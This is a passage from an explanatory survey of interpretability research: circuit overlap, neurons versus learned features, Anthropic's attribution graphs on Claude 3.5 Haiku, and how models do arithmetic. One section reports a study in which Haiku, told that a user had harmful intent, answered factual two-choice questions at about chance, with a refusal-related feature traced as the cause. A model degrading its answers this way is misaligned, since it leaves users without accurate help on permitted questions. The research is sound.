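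This also makes the gap of 0.7 points less informative. A model can do very little without most of its MLP blocks. If removing either of two circuits brings accuracy close to zero, the gap will be small however much the circuits differ. The random control also can't always match the circuit's mix of heads and blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a control drawn from outside the circuit.

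A further test avoids some of these problems. Li and Subramani took the components that the search keeps on every prompt, and divided each pair of circuits into a shared part and a part exclusive to each task. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by only 25% on the other tasks. Of the six circuits, only the one for addition was therefore specific to its task.

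In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appear in all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. Li and Subramani did not analyse the MLP blocks further, but they recorded where the heads attend from the last token, using 16 prompts per task. One head mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text, giving it 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink. Another attends to whatever the task is about, giving 47% of its attention to the names in IOI and 34% to the digits in addition. The third divides its attention between the beginning and the body. These look like general-purpose heads, although attention weights alone don't show what a head contributes to the answer.

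Shared components are therefore weak evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. Earlier researchers had found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and concluded that the model reuses one algorithm for both. Li and Subramani point out that the model might need those heads for every task. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to compare the two circuits with those for unrelated tasks.

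The search method changes the circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP produce component circuits for the same task that overlap by only 0.23 on average, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. RelP selects more attention heads and later layers. Its component circuits also have much lower necessity, so removing one does only slightly more harm than removing random components. A low gap for these circuits may be partly due to their poor quality.

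### Circuits made of single neurons

The specificity of neuron circuits doesn't come from their size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the harder science questions contains about 173 of 239,616 neurons. Removing them reduced the model's accuracy on those questions by more than half. The other five circuits are about 15 times as large on average, but removing one of them typically did only about half as much damage.

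This circuit probably doesn't contain the model's knowledge of science. The corrupted prompts only change the order of the answer options, so the search looks for neurons that connect the right answer to its letter. This may be why the circuits for the two sets of science questions overlap by 0.35 to 0.56, while almost all other pairs of neuron circuits barely overlap.

The clearest failure is IOI, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In GPT-2 small, attention heads perform most of the computation for this task, and a circuit of MLP neurons can't include them. True-or-false logic also had low necessity, but some of the models were already close to chance accuracy on it.

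The model could use a small common core of neurons across prompts and still have a reuse of only 3.9%, because the measure counts every neuron equally. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is about 24,000 neurons per prompt. The 173 neurons that recur on the harder science questions are less than 1% of these, yet the model depends on them heavily. Thousands of the others could matter only a little or only on some prompts. The 10% cut-off doesn't fully explain the low reuse, because neurons also had much lower reuse than components when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%.

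### Features as a middle ground

Units between a neuron and an MLP block in size might be both consistent and specific. Many researchers now use learned features as such units, such as the transcoder features used in a later case on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Li and Subramani tried EAP-IG with sparse autoencoder features in one model, Gemma 2 2B.

| | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91–100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
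| Gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average circuit size | – | 2,242 | 226 |

The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, and most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. They were also a tenth the size, but the comparison isn't exact, because the 10% limit on features applied only to those that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. The features also leave part of the model's signal unexplained, up to 53% of its variance in one layer, and the researchers kept that part intact during every ablation. A dictionary with four times as many features did not improve consistency on the three tasks they checked.

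The IOI results suggest why consistency might be hard to find. Li and Subramani found that removing the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the prompts had no effect, and the model still gave the right name every time. When they instead removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the right name became far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select a name differ from prompt to prompt. It would help to know how much damage removing an equally large random set of features does.

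### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Interpretability researchers first tried to understand individual neurons, but many looked "polysemantic", meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons, so each neuron contributes to several features.

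An invented example with two neurons and three features shows how this can work:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer detects a feature by multiplying the two neurons' values by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the later layer can set negative values to zero. If A and B are both present, each gives 0.5 instead of 1. The network can therefore store three features in two neurons with few errors as long as the features rarely occur together. But anyone who studies neuron 1 alone will find that all three features affect it.

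Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition is occurring. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, two neurons represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other, and there are only as many features as neurons.

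An MLP block that mixes features, for whatever reason, can appear in the circuits for unrelated tasks. Splitting the block into neurons helps only if the features line up with the neurons.

### The case for neurons

Several groups have recently argued that features line up with neurons better than most researchers believed. In an argument about circuit size, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders often used the numbers that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. The non-linear function in each neuron encourages features to align with single neurons during training, whereas the individual numbers in the block's output have no such special status.

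The researchers searched for subject–verb agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and ablated the MLP neurons outside each circuit by setting them to their averages. Using neuron activations instead of block outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP as the search method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. These circuits were as small as ones built from sparse autoencoder features, and they didn't require training a second network that reproduces the model imperfectly. However, the sentences came from only four simple templates. The researchers also left the attention heads intact, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism.

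They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search found 257 important neurons. The researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. On a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital more than half the time.

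### How many neurons have one job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata published in October 2026, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the best-known example in 2019, in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this to mean that later neurons would recover the car from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does so, and knows of no second published example.

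Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows from one job into related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had unrelated jobs. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI classed only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure is rough, because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

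In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger model from the same family. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A language model given a written description of a neuron was also 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that activated the neuron. This test is easy because the comparison text is random. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

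In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when the text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

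### Objections from other models and other texts

The 2.9% result comes from a single model that activates only part of itself on each token, using a router to send the token to a few "expert" MLP blocks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

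The number of neurons matters more than the share for anyone who has to read them. But it doesn't measure the size of a circuit, because it counts the neurons the model needs to predict all kinds of text, and a single behaviour may use far fewer. The rising numbers are also consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai planned to test separately.

Expert blocks may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

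In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objected that a neuron's description is only as good as the texts it is based on. Safety researchers mainly want to explain unexpected behaviour, so testingthewaters would like to see the descriptions tested on nonsense, on prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. testingthewaters did not show that the descriptions fail, but the gap is serious because a neuron could serve one function in ordinary text and another in texts that nobody sampled.

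### A readable neuron is not yet a circuit

Even if almost every neuron had one clear job, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together on a task. The label "adds John" describes what one neuron contributes, but researchers would also need to know how the model identified the question as being about the fourth Gospel, and whether it would have answered correctly without that neuron.

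The connections between neurons are much harder to simplify than the list of neurons. In the work on 200-neuron agreement circuits, researchers also pruned connections, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, and needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the Dallas example, the six labelled groups contain only 23 of the 257 neurons the search found.

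Readable neurons can be useful without a circuit that explains how the model produces a behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The researchers could also steer a model's behaviour with single neurons about as well as with trained methods.

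The Dallas example also suggests that Li and Subramani's measure of reuse may be too strict for neurons. A "say a capital" neuron could recur on every question about state capitals, but a "Texas" neuron should matter only when the answer depends on Texas. A question about Cleveland would need an "Ohio" neuron instead. The measure counts the Texas and Ohio neurons as unrelated, even though they do the same job in the same algorithm. A fairer test would group neurons by role before measuring how often they recur, then check that removing a group still harms its own task more than others. If reuse rose much higher and the circuits stayed specific, the inconsistency would have come from listing individual neurons instead of roles. Grouping neurons would require reliable descriptions of what they do, and researchers would have to fix the roles in advance, because broad enough groups would recur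 on every prompt of any task.

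## Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku: insight on about a quarter of prompts

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced a version of the Dallas question through one of their own models before anyone traced it through Llama's neurons. They described the work in two papers in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Circuit Tracing* and test it mostly on a small 18-layer model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

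The method explains one prompt at a time, so it can't average several mechanisms into one circuit. It also splits the MLP blocks into features and records how much of the computation those features miss. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Replacing MLP blocks with features

A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from the same input. It uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any token. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold.

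In a per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes only to the output of the block in its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads the stream at layer 3 can contribute to the imitated outputs of layer 3 and every later layer:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the imitated output of the MLP block in layer ℓ, and a(k) lists the activations of the features that take their input at layer k. The transcoder's learned matrix W(k→ℓ) converts those activations into a contribution to layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs, while a penalty keeps most features inactive.

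| Largest transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's approximation, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text. Small errors also build up across layers, because each layer's errors distort the input to the next. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, the best transcoder matched 59% of tokens with an average of 79 active features.

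### Building a graph for one prompt

A replacement that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to the original model. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt they want to explain:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention weights, its MLP outputs and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder, but freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
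3. At every layer and token, add whatever the transcoder missed, which is the real MLP output minus the imitated one. Each of these corrections becomes an error node.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes directly to every later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the resulting attribution graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
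6. Group similar features by hand, then change some of them in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After step 3, the corrected replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation. The match also holds only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, because another prompt would need different corrections.

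Freezing the attention weights makes the direct effects linear. Each edge's weight is the source feature's activation times a fixed number, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. In a hypothetical example, a "Texas" feature might receive 3.0 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from the token "state" and 0.5 from an error node. The researcher can explain 3.5 of the total 4.0, but can't trace the cause of the other 0.5 because error nodes have no incoming edges.

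To prune the graph, the researchers ignore the signs of the edge weights and scale them so that the weights entering each node add up to 1. To calculate a node's influence, they multiply these scaled weights along each path from the node to the output and add up the results. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph.

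### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both steps in the attribution graph. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both feed a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also contains direct edges from the "Dallas" features to the "Austin" features, so a shortcut works alongside the two-step route.

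They then tested the groups in Haiku itself. To suppress a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal values, which is a stronger change than removing them.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku's answer is no longer a capital |
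| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. This swap is the most convincing of the tests. Suppressing a group of features could change the answer simply by damaging the model, but damage is unlikely to produce the capital of California. Swaps to places that weren't US states also worked, though some required a stronger change.

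Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured these effects, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to fit the results. But some of the agreement between features is automatic, because they hold the activations before a chosen layer at fixed values, and the effects on features before that layer must therefore match the graph's direct edges. For this reason, they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

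### How much of the computation a graph covers

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features and tokens rather than error nodes. Completeness is the share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes.

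Suppose every node in a graph gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from error nodes, and every path from the input to the output has three edges. Completeness is then 0.8, and the replacement score is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, because each of the three edges loses a fifth of what is left.

On one example prompt, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. Their replacement score was probably much lower because their paths are longer. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

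Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%. This is how one graph changed as Ameisen and colleagues pruned it harder, with everything they removed counted as error:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are much larger than this one, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The diagrams in the papers show only some of these nodes. Ameisen and colleagues did not score these selections, because the diagrams are meant to leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem.

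A high replacement score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. A graph built from all of a model's neurons scores 1 because nothing is missing, but nobody could read it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested 30 prompts with only 10 to 100 active units allowed. One family of transcoders scored higher than plain neurons, and another did not.

### The estimate of a quarter

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. They don't report how many prompts they tried or how they chose them, and they judged for themselves which insights were satisfying.

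The success rate on Haiku's everyday work could easily be lower, because the researchers had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens and many real requests are longer. The one-quarter figure also doesn't measure how much of each answer they explained. All the published case studies come from the successful quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

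A failure to find a mechanism can also be hard to interpret. In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme before Haiku began the line. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

Completeness and replacement scores don't provide a better estimate, because they measure coverage, not whether a person learned anything true. A better study would draw prompts at random, have researchers write down predictions from each graph, and count how often changes to the model confirm them. When the method works, a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, but testing the predictions would take longer. Lindsey and colleagues called the method a stepping stone they expected to replace, and Anthropic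 later changed its priorities.

### Prompts that the graphs can't explain

Many failures come from reconstruction error. The transcoder lacks features for some concepts the model represents, so part of the signal ends up in error nodes. This is worst for obscure names and unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, for a program that searches for passwords. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not determine what had activated those features.

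Long chains of reasoning have the same problem even when each step has only a modest error. If features account for 80% of the input at each step, a researcher can trace 64% of the influence through two steps but only 26% through six. Longer chains also produce larger graphs, which are harder to read.

Long prompts were partly an engineering problem, but they also tend to make the graph more complicated. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges before pruning. Length doesn't always lower the scores, though. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses features that describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. Across 300 conversations, both completeness and the replacement score rose as turns increased from two to six. The paper doesn't establish why, but one possibility it raises is that longer conversations spread the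 computation over more features. Such graphs could cover more of the computation and still be harder to understand.

Each attribution graph explains one output token, which works well when that token reveals the model's choice. For example, Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers could trace that token to learn why it refused. But when an answer depends on several paragraphs of reasoning, it's often unclear which token to trace.

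The graphs also leave out inactive features, which makes it hard to explain why a model does not do something. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku names his sport. This suppression is essential to the answer, but the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", a name that Haiku doesn't recognise. To use this approach, a researcher has to think of a suitable second prompt.

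Features are also often narrower than the concept a researcher cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. The researchers therefore grouped features by hand, which is slow and subjective. Similar labels can also be misleading. Researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2026 that two similarly labelled features can be active on the same prompt while only one affects the output.

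### The same output by a different route

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could give the wrong explanation. It is trained only to match the outputs of the MLP blocks, and two different computations can produce the same outputs on all the training text.

Suppose an MLP block responds to the phrase "capital of", and this phrase and the name of a country always appear together in the training text. A transcoder feature that responds to the country's name would match the block's output every time. On "the capital of France", the error would be zero and the graph would trace the output to "France", although the model used "capital of". A researcher could discover the mistake only by changing one of the two signals or finding a prompt that contained one without the other.

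Cross-layer transcoders carry an extra risk because a single feature can replace computation that the model spreads over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With the cross-layer transcoder, features in the first layer replace the whole path, which makes the graph easier to read. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then keep reinforcing each other. If the model does this too, the cross-layer graph does not show it.

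Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem by making the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement, then comparing the effects. One layer after the change, these pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so reducing the reconstruction error is not enough to make the explanation faithful.

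The graphs contain real information about the model. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Most tests in the case studies are coarser. The researchers usually changed a group of features at once, and in the methods paper they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

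In one failed test, Lindsey and colleagues activated "unknown name" features on the question about Michael Jordan. The graphs suggested this would make Haiku decline to answer, but it did not decline. They say such failures were uncommon in their case studies. Since they selected the case studies for their success, the failure rate among all graphs could be higher.

### Explaining where the model attends

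Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For some prompts, why the head attended there is the only interesting part. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traced this to the earlier "Sally", an explanation that would fit any copied word. Similarly, when Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the letter to option B without showing how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

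In July 2025, the team published a way to fill this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that a head's score for a pair of positions depends on the product of what it reads at each. If features describe the residual stream at both positions, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ aᵢ · bⱼ · (fᵢ · W fⱼ), summed over all pairs i and j

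Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the attending position, and bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the attended position. The vectors fᵢ and fⱼ are the features' directions, and W combines the head's query and key weights. A constant term and the reconstruction error at each position enter the sum in the same way. ACC++, which traced IOI prompts, also splits attention scores, but it uses directions from the head's own weights instead of learned features.

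The researchers also need to know which heads carried the information along an edge, which is hard if the edge spans many layers. With ten heads per layer, a signal has eleven ways through each layer, counting the route that skips the heads, and so 11⁵ = 161,051 ways through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. With this method, however, effects through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, and the edges may be more specific to the prompt being studied.

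With these additions, the researchers could explain much more of the "Aunt Sally" example. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the title before the name, "Aunt", and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads match on names in general and on the names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what those heads could match on, Haiku suggested generic names for an aunt instead.

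They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this effect. They suspected that other heads were compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they had to change fewer than half as many.

For the question about World War II, the researchers found attention heads that attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the prompt calls for a choice between options. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed Haiku's answer accordingly. The graph also suggested that the "correct answer" features came from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the rest of the computation. The method therefore explains how Haiku selects the option marked as correct, but only partly explains how Haiku marks it.

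The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads responds if the colour and the fruit match, and another responds if they don't. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with "yellow". Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads was enough to turn Haiku's "Yes" into "No". The same heads seemed to help it check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

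Kamath and colleagues still could not fully explain attention. The scores at different positions compete, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Their method also lists these negative contributions, but a researcher has to search them by hand for the important ones.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

A November 2025 study applied these tools to a whole set of prompts. It appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary findings that the company asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The researchers wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a sentence before each question saying that the user planned to do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129), about what guessing would give.

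They considered three explanations. The harmful context might change which answer the model treats as true. A late step might reverse the choice after the attention heads have picked the right option. Or features related to refusal might stop the heads from picking the right option.

The model still seemed to recognise the truth under harm pressure. Its "correct answer" features were weaker than usual, but in about 93% of cases they were still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. There was also evidence against a late reversal, because the heads that select an answer were often already attending to the wrong option.

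The evidence pointed to interference with attention. The researchers gave the label "refuse and redirect" to a feature that is usually active when Haiku detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. At the position where the attention heads look for an answer, this feature interacts with "harm detection" features on the options and lowers the attention scores. In a typical answer-selecting head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" barely interacted with the "correct answer" features.

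Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. The researchers got the same result when they suppressed it only in the queries of some heads in the middle layers, which left the rest of the model's refusal signals in place. This makes it less likely that the first intervention worked only by switching off a general tendency to refuse.

The accuracy of 48.1% is also consistent with the attention scores becoming muddled. If Haiku had identified the right answer and then consistently chosen the other one, its accuracy would have been close to zero.

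The evidence is weaker for the "harm detection" half of the explanation. If these features draw attention away from the correct option, suppressing them there should restore the right answer, but it didn't do so consistently. Adding them to the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its detection of harm over many features and layers, so that suppressing one feature isn't enough. Part of the signal interacting with "refuse and redirect" was also reconstruction error, which they could not interpret.

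## Arithmetic: many rules of thumb or one algorithm

People learn at school to add the last digits first, carry if necessary, and move left. Researchers who look for a procedure like this inside a language model tend to find something messier, in which hundreds or thousands of neurons each narrow down the answer a little. Some conclude that the model uses a collection of rules of thumb rather than an algorithm. Others think the neurons are pieces of one algorithm, which looks messy only because people study it one piece at a time.

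### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic using many rules of thumb. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". Every number was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one step. They used only problems that the model answered correctly.

To locate the circuit, they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP block at a time with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far this moved the model towards the other problem's answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model do most of the computation. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when the outputs of all other components were set to their averages. That score is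 based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even if it gives a wrong number a slightly higher logit.

Nikankin and colleagues then looked at individual neurons in the last 16 layers. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and often saw a simple pattern. For example, one neuron is active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those answers. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer.

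An automatic procedure sorted the neurons into these types by comparing the problems on which a neuron had its strongest effect with the problems covered by a rule. It matched the neuron to the rule if the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. This gave at least one rule to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. But the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and the threshold allows many exceptions. The result therefore shows that simple descriptions roughly fit most of the neurons, which could also be true of neurons that belong to an algorithm.

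### How weak rules add up to an answer

Suppose a model has to add 36 and 59, and three rules apply. One adds 2.0 to the logit of every number from 80 to 110. Another adds 1.5 to numbers that end in 5, and the last adds 1.0 to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The rules and their strengths are invented:

| Candidate | From 80 to 110 | Ends in 5 | Remainder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
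| 95 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 85 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 105 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 98 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 65 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 94 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

No single rule identifies 95, but it is the only number that all three support. If the remainder rule fails, 95 ties with 85 and 105, and the model may give an answer that is off by ten.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether real heuristics work together like this. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The drop was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer and some neurons don't respond to every problem their rule covers.

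In a second test, the researchers worked out which rules applied to each problem and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons matched to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched the applicable rules reduced accuracy almost to zero. The same was true at every earlier stage of training they tested, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an older method.

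The paper considers two explanations for the model's mistakes. The model might have too few heuristics for some problems, or its heuristics might support the right answer too weakly. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, slightly more neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on those problems. This is thin evidence for the second explanation, because a model gives a wrong answer precisely when the right one has too little support compared with another. Measuring how strongly the same neurons supported the model's wrong answer would be more informative.

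### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers found a similar division of labour when they drew an attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates another for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit, with features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activating one for "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer without a separate carrying step.

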